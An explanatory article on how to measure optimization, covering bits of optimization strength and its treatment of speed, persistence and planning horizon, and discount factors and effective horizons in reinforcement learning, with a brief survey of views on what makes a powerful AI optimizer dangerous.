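# Time in optimization: speed, planning horizon and discounting

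## Optimization as hitting a small target, and where time drops out

Optimization, in the broad sense used by researchers on artificial intelligence (AI), is any process that steers some part of the world into a small set of preferred outcomes. An optimizer is whatever does the steering. It could be a person planning a journey, a chess program or natural selection, which have little in common except that each regularly produces results that would almost never occur by chance. A standard example comes from *Optimization* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Randomly shuffling the atoms of a Toyota Corolla will practically never produce a vehicle, while shuffling only the parts of its air conditioner will almost always leave a car with a broken air conditioner.

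Any such process may be quick or slow, aim at the next minute or the next century, and produce results that last or fall apart. The usual measure of optimization leaves out these aspects of time, and people who worry about dangerous AI disagree about how much they matter.

Measuring optimization requires a set of outcomes and a ranking of them. An outcome is one possible result, such as a finished chess game or a design for a car. A preference ordering ranks the outcomes from worst to best, with ties allowed, but doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. No mind has to hold this ordering. Natural selection works as though it ranked organisms by how well they replicate, and Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) treats even a crater as an optimizing system, because probes that land on its slopes roll to the bottom. The target region is the set of outcomes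 that the chosen ordering ranks at least as high as the one the optimizer reached, so a better result means a smaller target region.

### Counting bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turns the size of the target region into a number. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Divide by the number of all possible outcomes, which gives the chance that a random pick would do as well. Then take the negative logarithm to base 2:

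optimization strength = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

Yudkowsky calls this quantity, measured in bits, "optimization power", but "strength" is less ambiguous because Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) reserves "power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with physics.

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good and −log₂(2/8) is 2. The best outcome scores 3 bits, since each additional bit halves the target region, and the worst scores 0, since all eight outcomes are at least as good. Ties lower the score. If someone flips three coins and wants as many heads as possible, three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1, because four of the eight possible sequences do at least that well.

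If only one outcome in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) hits the target, the strength is 20 bits. A target of exactly one in a million comes to 19.9 bits, according to the *Optimization* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the online forum that hosts most of these essays. "Twenty bits" and "one in a million" are therefore nearly interchangeable.

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely. When they aren't, we add up their probabilities instead, and the strength of the optimization becomes the negative logarithm of the probability that an outcome at least this good would have occurred without an optimizer. The score therefore depends on which baseline probabilities we choose. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and thinks finding the right default probabilities is basically the entire problem. Yudkowsky accepts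 that nobody can calculate the exact score for the vast majority of real problems, and offers it as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate.

The number can also be treated as evidence of an optimizer. It measures how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present, so a very high score suggests that there was one. But one reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that if any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a result of 10 bits is evidence against one, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

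The measure captures well how the outcome of a process can be easier to predict than its course. Yudkowsky notes that someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could be fairly sure of losing even if they couldn't predict its moves. The score depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't reflect the course of the process, including how long it took.

### Three machines with the same score

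Imagine a lock with twenty on/off switches. Exactly one of the 2²⁰ possible settings opens it. The preference ordering has two ranks, with open above shut. Three machines, called Fast, Slow and Drifting, each work on such a lock, starting from a wrong setting.

Fast opens its lock in one second. Slow takes a century. Slow could be a simple motor that tries a new setting every fifty minutes, which would get through all 1,048,576 settings in just under a hundred years, and the right one may come last. Drifting also opens its lock in one second, but its switches are loose, and within the hour a few of them slip and the lock shuts again.

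Each machine reached the one setting out of 1,048,576 that opens the lock, so each scores 20 bits. The calculation does not use the hitting time, which is when a machine first enters the target region.

Optimization speed is strength divided by hitting time. Fast has a strength of 20 bits and takes 1 second, so its speed is 20 bits per second. Slow has the same strength but takes a century, or about 3.16 billion seconds, so its speed is about 0.0000000063 bits per second, which is one bit every five years. Their speeds differ by a factor of about three billion.

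Drifting and Fast both work at 20 bits per second, so telling them apart requires checking their locks again later. After an hour, Fast's lock still scores 20 bits, but Drifting's is shut and scores 0, because every setting is at least as good as a shut lock. The formula scores an outcome but doesn't specify when to measure it.

An early commenter on *Optimization* made the general complaint that if one ignores time, the number of attempts and resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which is what Slow does. Yudkowsky had already suggested in the essay that a measure of intelligence should divide strength by the resources used, and other writers have since proposed other fixes.

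Smaller targets need not take longer to hit, so strength need not track time even indirectly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) describes writing out ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce one almost at once. Ten million digits that make a nice song when played as a music file are a much larger target, worth fewer bits, but seem far harder to produce. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who has already spotted the short program. A searcher who could only submit strings to a black box and receive a yes or a no would find it the harder of the two. Both points seem right, because the time a search takes depends on the search method, and a count of outcomes contains no information about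 the method.

### Agents, rewards and episodes

Most of the argument about time and AI concerns systems that take many actions in a row. Its vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The agent is the part that chooses, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and the sequence of states is a trajectory. For the lock, a state is a setting of the twenty switches, an action flips one of them, and the designer might set a reward of 1 for opening it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the standard theory assumes the state contains everything the agent needs to choose well, whereas real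 agents often observe only part of it and have to rely on memory.

The aim, in the formulation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, is a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

R₀ + R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Here R₀ is the reward at the start and T is the last step that counts. The steps from the start to T form an episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot, whose episode might end when it reaches its goal or falls over. Other tasks, such as cooling a data centre, have no natural end, so the usual approach is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight.

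The boundary at T is important for safety. Training adds up rewards within the episode, so nothing that happens afterwards changes the sum, and training puts no direct pressure on the agent to care about later events. The agent may still come to care about them.

The way the designer assigns reward determines whether the total for an episode depends on timing. In a 100-step episode with the lock, if opening it gives a single reward of 1, an agent gets the same total whether it opens the lock at step 5 or step 95. If every step with the lock open gives a reward of 1, an agent that opens it at step 11 and keeps it open gets 90. One that opens it at step 91 and keeps it open gets 10, and one that opens it at step 11 but finds it closed again at step 12 gets 1. The second scheme therefore distinguishes Fast, Slow and Drifting, which the count of bits could not do.

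### Speed, horizon and persistence

How fast an optimizer reaches its target, how far ahead it aims, and how long its result lasts are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

Speed is the simplest of the three, since it requires only measures of optimization strength and elapsed time. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky contrasts natural selection, which takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, with human programmers, who can design a machine of a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

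How far ahead an optimizer plans is part of how it chooses, and the result alone may not show it. Suppose that each switch on the lock clicks when it is in the right position. A machine that uses only the next click will set the switches one after another, gaining one bit from each, and will finish with the same 20 bits as a machine that worked out the whole combination in advance. Similarly, natural selection produced cats and butterflies without looking ahead.

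The static measure also does not count progress toward a goal. Altair calls the degree to which a state is optimized a "timeless, static feature" of that state. If the goal is to get rock samples from another planet back to Earth, samples in a rocket ready for launch score no higher than samples that blew up with the rocket. An agent that looks ahead would treat those two situations very differently. Looking ahead can mean either caring about later outcomes or simulating them, and an agent can care about next year while simulating only the next few steps before it acts.

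*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and continues to do so when disturbed. A program that finds the square root of two by repeated small corrections still reaches the right answer if someone overwrites its estimate halfway through. A building crew that finds a wall missing replaces it. A satellite does not meet the definition, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a nudge. Flint's test is whether the system would still reach its target after interference, rather than how improbable the final state is, as in Yudkowsky's definition.

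A result can also last simply because nothing disturbs it. Fast's lock stays open because its switches are stiff, so it would stay open even if Fast were removed. Drifting's lock could stay open too if a machine reset each switch as it slipped, but only as long as the machine kept working.

### The dispute over danger

Writers on AI risk disagree about which of these properties makes an optimizer dangerous. Some fear systems with long horizons, which pursue goals in the distant future. Yudkowsky emphasized strength instead, writing that the notion of a powerful optimization process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale, and that an AI with only a very weak ability to steer the future could do little of either. Others think speed is dangerous whatever the system's goal, because people need time to notice a problem and respond.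 Still others worry that steps chosen only for their immediate results can add up to distant outcomes that nobody chose.

These views imply different things about a very strong, very fast AI system that gives no weight to anything after the end of a one-hour episode. If the danger comes from a long horizon, the system is fairly safe. If it comes from strength or speed, an hour may be enough to do harm. If short steps add up, the danger depends on what happens when someone runs the system for thousands of hours in a row.

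## Whether a measure of optimization should include time

The count of bits gives Fast and Slow the same score, and there is a reasonable case for leaving it that way. The score describes how good the result was, while time is a resource the machine uses to get it, like energy, memory and attempts. If we keep the two separate, we can say that Fast and Slow achieved the same result but took very different amounts of time.

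### Time as a cost

Yudkowsky's suggestion of dividing strength by the resources used follows this logic. The economist Robin Hanson objected that division makes little sense and recommended a production function instead, which describes how output depends on each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky agreed that division is "a very naive method". Suppose one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but Yudkowsky suspects that the second mind is much better designed.

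Random guessing shows why. A machine that makes one guess per second and keeps the best result gains about one bit each time its number of guesses doubles. It has roughly 10 bits after 1,024 seconds (17 minutes) and roughly 20 bits after 1,048,576 seconds (12 days). Its average speed falls from about 0.01 bits per second to about 0.00002, although the machine hasn't changed. The mind in Yudkowsky's example would have to gain forty bits, rather than one, from doubling its time.

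Yudkowsky resorts to comparing optimizers that have the same resources. Natural selection had 3.85 billion years and, by Yudkowsky's figure, 10⁴⁴ experiments, and human engineers with the same resources would produce far better designs. This comparison gives only a partial ordering, because one machine may be ahead after an hour and another after a year. It also requires knowing how each optimizer would do with the other's resources, and a commenter pointed out that we have no such data for the 40-bit and 80-bit minds.

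Comparing optimizers at equal budgets is good enough for many purposes, but it treats time only as a resource that gets used up. Delay can also change the outcome, as when an ambulance arrives after the patient has died.

### Whole histories as outcomes

The static measure can handle the ambulance example if an outcome is a whole history, from the start of the period to the end, instead of a final state. The patient reaches hospital by ten o'clock in some histories but not in others, so one can rank the histories, count those at least as good as the actual one, and apply the usual formula.

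Considering histories also helps explain behaviour that looks pointless from its end state. Someone who buys three train tickets and ends up back at home has gained nothing if only the final location counts, but may have enjoyed the trip. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* says that a process going round in circles is not optimizing, unless the states along the way are valuable in themselves.

Altair prefers to rank only states. In a comment quoted in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), Altair argues that the goodness of later states "totally screens off" that of earlier ones, so there is no need to add up the goodness of states along the way. If an agent values having seen or done something, its memory of the event is part of the final state, so the ranking can account for it. This works when events leave reliable traces, but less well for a day of pain that everyone has forgotten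 or a false memory of a pleasant day.

A more serious difficulty is that there are so many possible histories that it is easy to find one that fits. If someone flips a coin twenty times and then declares that the exact sequence was the goal, the result scores 20 bits. *Defining optimization*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that studies the mathematics of agents, lists this among the hard cases for any definition, because any trajectory can be described as exactly what the system was optimizing for. Dovetail doesn't consider the problem a serious threat, but thinks a good definition has to clear it up. Yudkowsky's remedy is to treat complicated goals as improbable from the start. He gives almost no credence to the idea that a lottery "wanted" six particular numbers to win, but plenty to the idea that a chess player wants to win.

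The other difficulty is the baseline. A single switch observed for ten steps has 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible histories. It is on throughout in only one of them, so staying on scores 10 bits if all histories count equally. But counting them equally assumes that an unattended switch is set at random at every step, and most switches stay where they are. Counting histories therefore requires an assumption about how the world changes when nobody is steering it, which counting states does not.

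### Measuring along the trajectory

Altair's own approach still measures optimization in bits, but tracks how the number changes as the system moves between states. Altair calls a state's strength, in the sense used here, its absolute optimization. Relative optimization is the difference in strength between two states. For example, a system that goes from a 3-bit state to a 10-bit state has gained 7 bits. This difference doesn't include how long the change took, so Altair adds a rate in the *Draft* on the optimization toolbox.

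Dovetail's page *Optimization* lists two basic measures for a trajectory that climbs an ordering, how far it climbs and how long it takes. With probabilities over the states, these become bits and bits per unit of time. Dovetail's page *Order-theoretic optimization* treats time as a second ordering, in which only the order of moments matters. With just these two orderings, one can tell whether a trajectory is climbing, but not whether it is climbing more strongly than another, so probabilities are needed for that comparison.

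A rate can be taken over the whole period or moment by moment, and Altair suggests plotting the whole curve. The toolbox draft has three examples that all end with strong optimization. In one, strength grows exponentially, which Altair considers extremely common. In another, it falls at first and later overtakes the exponential curve, as happens when an agent gives something up now to do better later. In the last, it stays low for a long time and then rises sharply, perhaps because an agent was gathering knowledge and resources until it was ready to use them. An average speed would hide these differences, and a measurement halfway through could rank the three in the wrong order.

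The shape of the curve depends heavily on how the ordering ranks the unfinished states. An example is the lock with twenty switches that click when they are right, and a machine that starts with all of them wrong and corrects one per second from left to right.

- If the ordering ranks settings by how many switches are right before the first wrong one, the machine gains exactly 1 bit every second.
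- If the ordering ranks them by the total number of correct switches, the machine has only 0.8 bits after ten seconds, because a random setting does that well more than half the time. It has 15.6 bits after nineteen seconds, and the last switch adds 4.4.
- If the ordering recognizes only open and shut, the machine has nothing for nineteen seconds and then gains 20 bits at once.

The average is 1 bit per second in each case. A sudden jump in optimization speed may therefore come from the machine or merely from an ordering that gives no credit for partial progress.

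Some systems also move up an ordering without any help. Altair's "counterfactual optimization" corrects for this by subtracting the average gain over a set of starting states from the gain of the trajectory in question. If the system usually gains 3 bits in an hour and this time it gained 10, the trajectory's counterfactual optimization is 7 bits. Altair hopes this will help with the bottle cap, a standard puzzle in this literature. A cap makes it far more likely that the water will still be in the bottle tomorrow, yet few people would call the cap an optimizer. One reader thought the correction missed the point, arguing that a cap is not an optimizer because it stops keeping the water in if its surroundings change.

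That is close to Flint's view. *The ground of optimization* compares a ball rolling down a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot that aims to get it to the bottom. A nudge does not stop either system. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball without a robot, but a capable robot would lift the ball over. Flint would measure robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how severe they can be, before it stops heading for its target. This definition involves time, because the disturbances happen along the way, but it does not involve speed. Flint's square-root program still counts as an optimizing system if overwriting its estimate makes it take longer.

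Anyone testing robustness still has to decide how long to wait. Altair imagines a "glider gun" in the Game of Life, a simulated world of black and white cells. The gun is a pattern that keeps emitting small moving shapes called gliders. Altair proposes flipping one cell, running the world for 1,000 generations and counting the gliders, then repeating this for every cell on the board. A damaged gun that needed 1,500 generations to repair itself would fail this test.

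Robustness can be measured in bits. Suppose that opening a window would leave a room 8 degrees colder after an hour if the heater stayed at its current setting, but only half a degree colder if the thermostat can respond. The thermostat has shrunk the effect of the disturbance by a factor of 16, which is 4 bits. J. Bostock, a LessWrong writer, has proposed a measure based on this kind of comparison. It needs no preference ordering, and it depends explicitly on when the disturbance happens and when its effect is measured. One minute after the window opens, the heater has barely warmed up, so the score is close to zero. The drawback is that a faulty thermostat that holds the room firmly at 40 degrees scores as well as one that keeps it comfortable.

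*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers how to score a trajectory using only a ranking of its states. If the task has a last step, one can score the state there. If it goes on indefinitely, somebody has to choose when to score the state. Averaging over the states isn't possible, because a ranking contains no distances and so has no halfway point between the best state and the fifth best. Replacing the ranks with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on would permit averages, but the essay calls this an unjustified hack. One could also require every state to be at least as good as the one before, but that would rule out any agent that accepts a temporary loss.

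The problem is worse when outcomes depend on chance. The essay compares an agent that reaches the best or the third best state with equal probability and an agent that reaches the second best or the fourth best. If the second agent nearly always reaches the second best state, it is not clear which agent has done better, and a ranking alone is not enough to decide. Altair's bits allow a comparison because they are numbers. One can run a reference agent that does nothing in particular, find how probable each state is at each step, score the real agent against those probabilities, and add up the scores. The essay points out that this is the same as giving the agent a reward at every step and adding up what it collects. It concludes that a pure ranking may not be a very useful foundation. I find no good reply to that in Altair's or Dovetail's drafts, which bring in probabilities as soon as they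 need to compare two trajectories.

### Three targets with a deadline

Most of these choices become clearer once the target includes a time. Given a deadline T, a trajectory can be in the target region at time T, be in it at least once by T, or be in it throughout the period up to T. The second condition is the same as having a hitting time no later than T.

A trajectory that is in the region throughout is there at T, and one that is there at T has been there at least once. So for any baseline, "throughout" is at least as hard to achieve by chance as "at T", which is at least as hard as "at least once". The optimization strengths follow the same order. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* draws a similar distinction between ways of scoring a trajectory. Scoring it by its best state favours agents that hit a peak once, while scoring it by its worst state favours agents that keep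 things from getting worse, and there are compromises between the two.

At the one-hour deadline, Fast's lock is open. Drifting's lock has been open at least once but is shut again. Slow's lock has probably not opened.

#### Staying in a quarter of the states

Suppose the target region contains a quarter of all states, and a system stays in it for ten steps. How impressive this is depends on what would have happened to the state without an optimizer.

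If each step draws a new state at random, the probability of being in the region all ten times is (1/4)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, and the strength is 20 bits. If the state never changes by itself, it stays in the region whenever it starts there, so the probability is 1/4 and the strength is 2 bits. In an intermediate case, the state starts at random, and at each later step it has a 90% chance of staying the same and a 10% chance of being redrawn. A state in the region therefore has a 92.5% chance of being there one step later, and the strength for all ten steps is about 3 bits.

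| What chance does to the state | In the region throughout | In the region at step 10 | In the region at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraws it at every step | 20 bits | 2 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Redraws it one step in ten, on average | 3.0 bits | 2 bits | 1.3 bits |
| Never changes it | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The middle column is the same in every row because a state drawn at random has a one-in-four chance of being in the region, whether or not the draw was recent. The static measure corresponds to that column. It can leave out the dynamics here only because it applies to a single moment and the baseline happens to have the same probabilities at every step.

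The score also depends on the length of a step. If each step lasts a minute, the system stays in the region for ten minutes. Dividing the same ten minutes into twenty half-minute steps, while still assuming that chance redraws the state at every step, doubles the score to 40 bits, though the optimizer has done nothing more. The number of redraws should depend on how often chance actually redraws the state, not on how finely the observer divides the time. If chance redraws the state at random moments, once a minute on average, then staying in the region for the full ten minutes scores about 12.8 bits, and using shorter steps brings the calculation closer to that figure.

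This also affects how Fast compares with a machine that holds a loose lock open. If the switches are stiff, staying open for an hour adds nothing to the original 20 bits. If something shakes the switches into a random setting every second, staying open for an hour scores 20 bits for each of 3,600 seconds, or 72,000 bits. The holding machine has to do more as the shaking gets longer and more violent.

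#### A million tries before the deadline

"At least once by T" works in the opposite direction, since more time makes success by chance more likely. If a million random tries are made before the deadline at a 20-bit target, each with a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of hitting it, the probability that all of them miss is (1 − 1/1,048,576)¹,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.385. The probability of at least one hit is therefore about 0.615, so hitting the target by the deadline is worth only about 0.7 bits.

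| Random tries before the deadline | Strength of hitting the target by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 500,000 | 1.4 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7 bits |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001 bits |

At first, each doubling of the deadline removes about one bit, and after a few million tries no bits are left. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* describes the extreme case, a system whose trajectories eventually spread out over all its states. Any target of reasonable size then gets hit sooner or later, and optimization can only be a temporary property of a trajectory. Hitting the target at least once therefore counts for 0 bits for any optimizer if there is no deadline.

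The same idea lets us score speed without dividing by time. We rank histories by hitting time, with earlier better, and base the score on how likely a random process was to reach the target at least as soon. Suppose the random process tries one random setting of a lock's switches each second. Fast opened its lock within a second, enough for one random try, so it scores 20 bits. Slow took a century, in which random tries would have opened the lock about 3,000 times, so it scores practically nothing. These scores match most people's sense of what the two machines achieved much better than the static count does.

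The score also depends on how often the shaking occurs. If it comes at random moments, once every fifty minutes on average, Slow's score rises to about 0.7 bits, because the shaking would have had a 63% probability of opening the lock within the century. Fast's score rises to 31.6 bits, because there probably wouldn't have been any shaking during its one second. Every score of this kind has to be reported with the baseline dynamics, the deadline and, if time comes in steps, the length of a step. Two published figures that leave these out can't be compared. A rate in bits per second needs the same details, even though it looks like a property of the machine alone and physics limits how fast any machine can work.

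### Comparing whole distributions over paths

The measures so far ask whether a trajectory reached a chosen target. One can instead ask how far an optimizer changes the probabilities of all possible trajectories, using relative entropy, a standard quantity from information theory. Let P(h) be the probability of history h with the optimizer at work, and Q(h) its probability under the baseline. Then

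relative entropy = sum over all histories h of P(h) × log₂(P(h) ÷ Q(h))

The measure is zero if the optimizer does not change the probabilities, and grows as the optimizer makes the world follow paths that would rarely occur by chance.

If an optimizer always achieves a target like those above, such as staying in the region throughout, its relative entropy is at least the strength of that target in bits. The two are equal when the optimizer rules out the histories that fail and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Any relative entropy above that minimum measures steering that the target did not require.

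Suppose there are sixteen states, four of them in the target region, and chance redraws the state at each of ten steps. An optimizer that keeps the state in the region, but leaves it equally likely to be any of the four at each step, has a relative entropy of 20 bits. One that holds it in a single state in the region has 40. Both meet the target, and the extra 20 bits come from a restriction that the target doesn't require. In the example of the million tries, an optimizer that only rules out the histories in which every try misses needs 0.7 bits, while one that always hits on the first try and leaves the rest to chance needs 20. Relative entropy over paths therefore measures speed, persistence and side effects together.

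The measure ignores the preference ordering. A machine that holds the state in the worst quarter of the states scores as well as one that holds it in the best quarter, and so does a machine that forces a coin through a meaningless sequence of heads and tails. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested a variant that restores the ordering by replacing the probability of each outcome with the probability of doing at least that well, both for the optimizer and for the baseline. Under this variant, an agent that always gets the same outcome receives its static score, while one that spreads evenly over the worst four of eight equally likely outcomes scores slightly below 0.

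Relative entropy also fails as a measure when the optimizer does something the baseline never does. If a state never changes by itself, a history in which it changes has baseline probability zero, so a machine that changes it even once has infinite relative entropy. Adding a little randomness to the baseline makes the score finite, but the score then depends on how much randomness one adds.

Much of this work was done in the hope of finding one natural measure of optimization that applies everywhere, like the one Claude Shannon found for information. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reports evidence against that hope. The examples here are further evidence against it, because each formula is sensible for some question, and choosing between them takes a good deal of information about the world.

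### When results arrive and how far ahead a system aims

A squirrel buries an acorn and forgets it, and a century later there is an oak. Suppose instead that a forester plants an acorn in the same spot because the village will want shade in a hundred years. The oak takes the same time to grow in both cases and, if the baseline is the same, has the same score at every deadline, even though only the forester was aiming that far ahead.

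This limitation applies to every measure in this section that takes only the path and the baseline as inputs. If two systems produce the same probabilities over histories, any formula built from those probabilities gives them the same number, even if they work differently inside. A long deadline doesn't help, because setting T to a hundred years tests whether the oak is there in a hundred years, not whether anyone intended it. A forester who has bought the land but planted nothing scores zero on trees, even though the forester's plan extends further into the future than anything the squirrel will do.

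Changing the task can distinguish systems that otherwise look alike. Suppose one switch on the lock is jammed and moves only while three others are in the wrong position. A machine that never moves a switch out of its correct position gets stuck. A machine that looks ahead moves the three switches to the wrong position, fixes the jammed one, and then moves the three back. Its trajectory gets worse before it gets better, like the investing curve in Altair's toolbox draft, and Altair suggests that such a dip could indicate an agent. The dip is weak evidence by itself, because a machine that occasionally moves switches at random would also get past the jam, and a ball with enough speed will roll over a ridge into a deeper valley without planning.

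A better approach is to ask which goal best predicts what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a quantity called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is roughly how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes). The method adapts a technique for inferring goals from behaviour, and it also works with a family of candidate utility functions. In principle, one could compare a utility function that counts only the next hour with one that counts the next year, and see which predicts the choices better.

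A system's choices can show whether it has a short-term or a long-term goal only if the two goals would lead to different actions in the situations observed. If the best way to do well this year is to do well this hour, the choices fit both goals equally well, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. Even when the choices do fit one goal better, they show only what the system acts as if it cares about. They don't show how many steps it simulates before acting, because a system that has memorized far-sighted moves makes the same choices as one that works them out.

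## Discount factors, effective horizons and planning depth

It is hard to tell from a system's behaviour how much it cares about the distant future, but the designer of a reinforcement-learning agent can set this directly. The usual method is geometric discounting, which multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The agent then tries to maximize

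R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.99 after one step, 0.90 after ten and 0.37 after a hundred. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic, because only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally, and in a task that never ends their sum may be infinite.

Discounting also gives an agent a reason to be quick. Without it, a single reward of 1 for opening the lock is worth the same at step 5 as at step 95, but with γ = 0.99 it is worth 0.95 at step 5 and 0.38 at step 95.

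### How far a discount factor reaches

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The total is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, and everything after the first term is just γ times the whole sum. So S = 1 + γS, which gives

S = 1/(1 − γ)

A common rule of thumb takes the total discount weight, 1/(1 − γ), as the agent's horizon in steps, which gives 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The steps after the first n have a combined weight of γⁿ/(1 − γ), a fraction γⁿ of the total. Since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, about 37% of the weight still lies beyond this horizon.

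Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses a definition that makes the cut-off explicit. The ε-effective horizon is the smallest number of steps that leaves at most a fraction ε of the weight for later. For geometric discounting it is

log ε ÷ log γ, rounded up

Covering 95% of the weight corresponds to ε = 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the division gives 298.07, which rounds up to an effective horizon of 299 steps, about three times the rule of thumb.

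| γ | Rule of thumb, 1/(1 − γ) | Weight beyond it | Steps covering half the weight | Steps covering 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 7 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 37% | 693 | 2,995 |

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, ignoring rewards past the ε-effective horizon changes a policy's value by at most a fraction ε of the largest possible discounted total. This guarantee doesn't hold without a cap on rewards, because a large enough reward can outweigh any discount.

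An example in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) shows how the best choice depends on the discount factor γ. The agent can go left for 10 points immediately or right for 200 points four steps later. The right branch is worth 200γ⁴, which exceeds 10 when γ is above about 0.47. An agent with γ = 0.48 has an effective horizon of less than two steps by the 1/(1 − γ) rule of thumb, but it still chooses the reward four steps away.

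In the second example, going left still gives 10 points at once, while going right gives nothing, then 50 points, then a loss of 50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted agent goes left because it barely values the 50 points. A very far-sighted one also goes left, because it weights the later loss almost as much as the gain, so this choice alone doesn't show which kind of agent made it.

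Switches of this kind also occur in larger tasks. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that puts extra value on gathering information with a planner that values only reward. On two tasks that call for several observations before acting, the two behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the information-gathering agent's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other. Most of the change came between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, a small increase in γ that multiplies the effective horizon by five.

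### From steps to calendar time

All these horizons are measured in steps, and γ doesn't specify how long a step lasts. With γ = 0.99, the rule of thumb gives 100 seconds for an agent that acts once a second and 100 days for one that acts once a day. For the machine called Slow, which tries a setting every fifty minutes, 95% of the weight would fall within about ten days, compared with five minutes for a machine that tries one every second.

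If an engineer makes an agent act faster without changing γ, the agent's horizon gets shorter in real time. With a γ of 0.99, going from one action a second to ten cuts the 95% horizon from five minutes to thirty seconds. To keep the original discounting per second, the engineer has to replace γ with its tenth root, about 0.999. An agent that acts once a second would need a γ of about 0.9999999 to have a 95% horizon of roughly a year.

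### Discounting as a risk of ending

An agent that discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step makes the same choices as an agent with no impatience that faces a constant probability 1 − γ of the process ending at each step. The second agent's chance of surviving t steps is γᵗ, so a reward due at step t is worth γᵗ times its size on average. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives this as one justification for geometric discounting. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that the two agents assign the same value to every policy.

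On this reading, the rule of thumb gives the average length of the process. With γ = 0.99, the process has a 1% risk of ending at each step, so it lasts 100 steps on average and has a 37% chance of lasting longer than that.

If the agent doesn't know the risk, the discount per step is steep at first and then becomes shallow. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in a safe world, where each step carries a 1% risk of ending, or a dangerous one, where the risk is 50%. Its chance of surviving the first step is 74.5%. But an agent that has survived ten steps is almost certainly in the safe world, so its chance of surviving the eleventh is 98.9%.

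Sozou showed in 1998 that if the possible risk rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). Weighting rewards by this formula is called hyperbolic discounting, and many experiments suggest that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way. Fedus and colleagues tested it in a simple world where an agent chooses between paths. Longer paths lead to larger rewards, and the risk of dying varies from one episode to the next without the agent seeing it. Hyperbolic discounting estimated the value of the paths almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002. The best single γ they tried had an error of 0.566, although it still picked out the best path.

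### Agents that reverse their own plans

Suppose a person can take $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. If they discount hyperbolically with k = 0.2 per day, they value tomorrow's offer at about $917,000 and take the million now. If the choice is instead between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, they value the offers at about $13,500 and $14,800 and plan to wait for the larger one. When day 365 arrives, the choice is again between today and tomorrow, and they take the million.

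Geometric discounting never causes such a reversal, because the later offer is worth 1.1γ times the earlier one however far away both are. The economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent rule among those that depend solely on the delay from the present. A consistent rule must reduce a reward's value by the same proportion for each extra day of delay, and only powers of a fixed number do this.

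Lattimore and Hutter extended this to rules that may change as the agent ages. An agent sticks to its plans in every environment only if the relative weights of any two future dates never change. This also explains why uncertainty about risk need not lead to reversals. Someone who survives 365 days has learned that the risk is probably low, and they will still wait for the larger sum if they take this into account. They reverse their plan only if they return each day to their original uncertainty.

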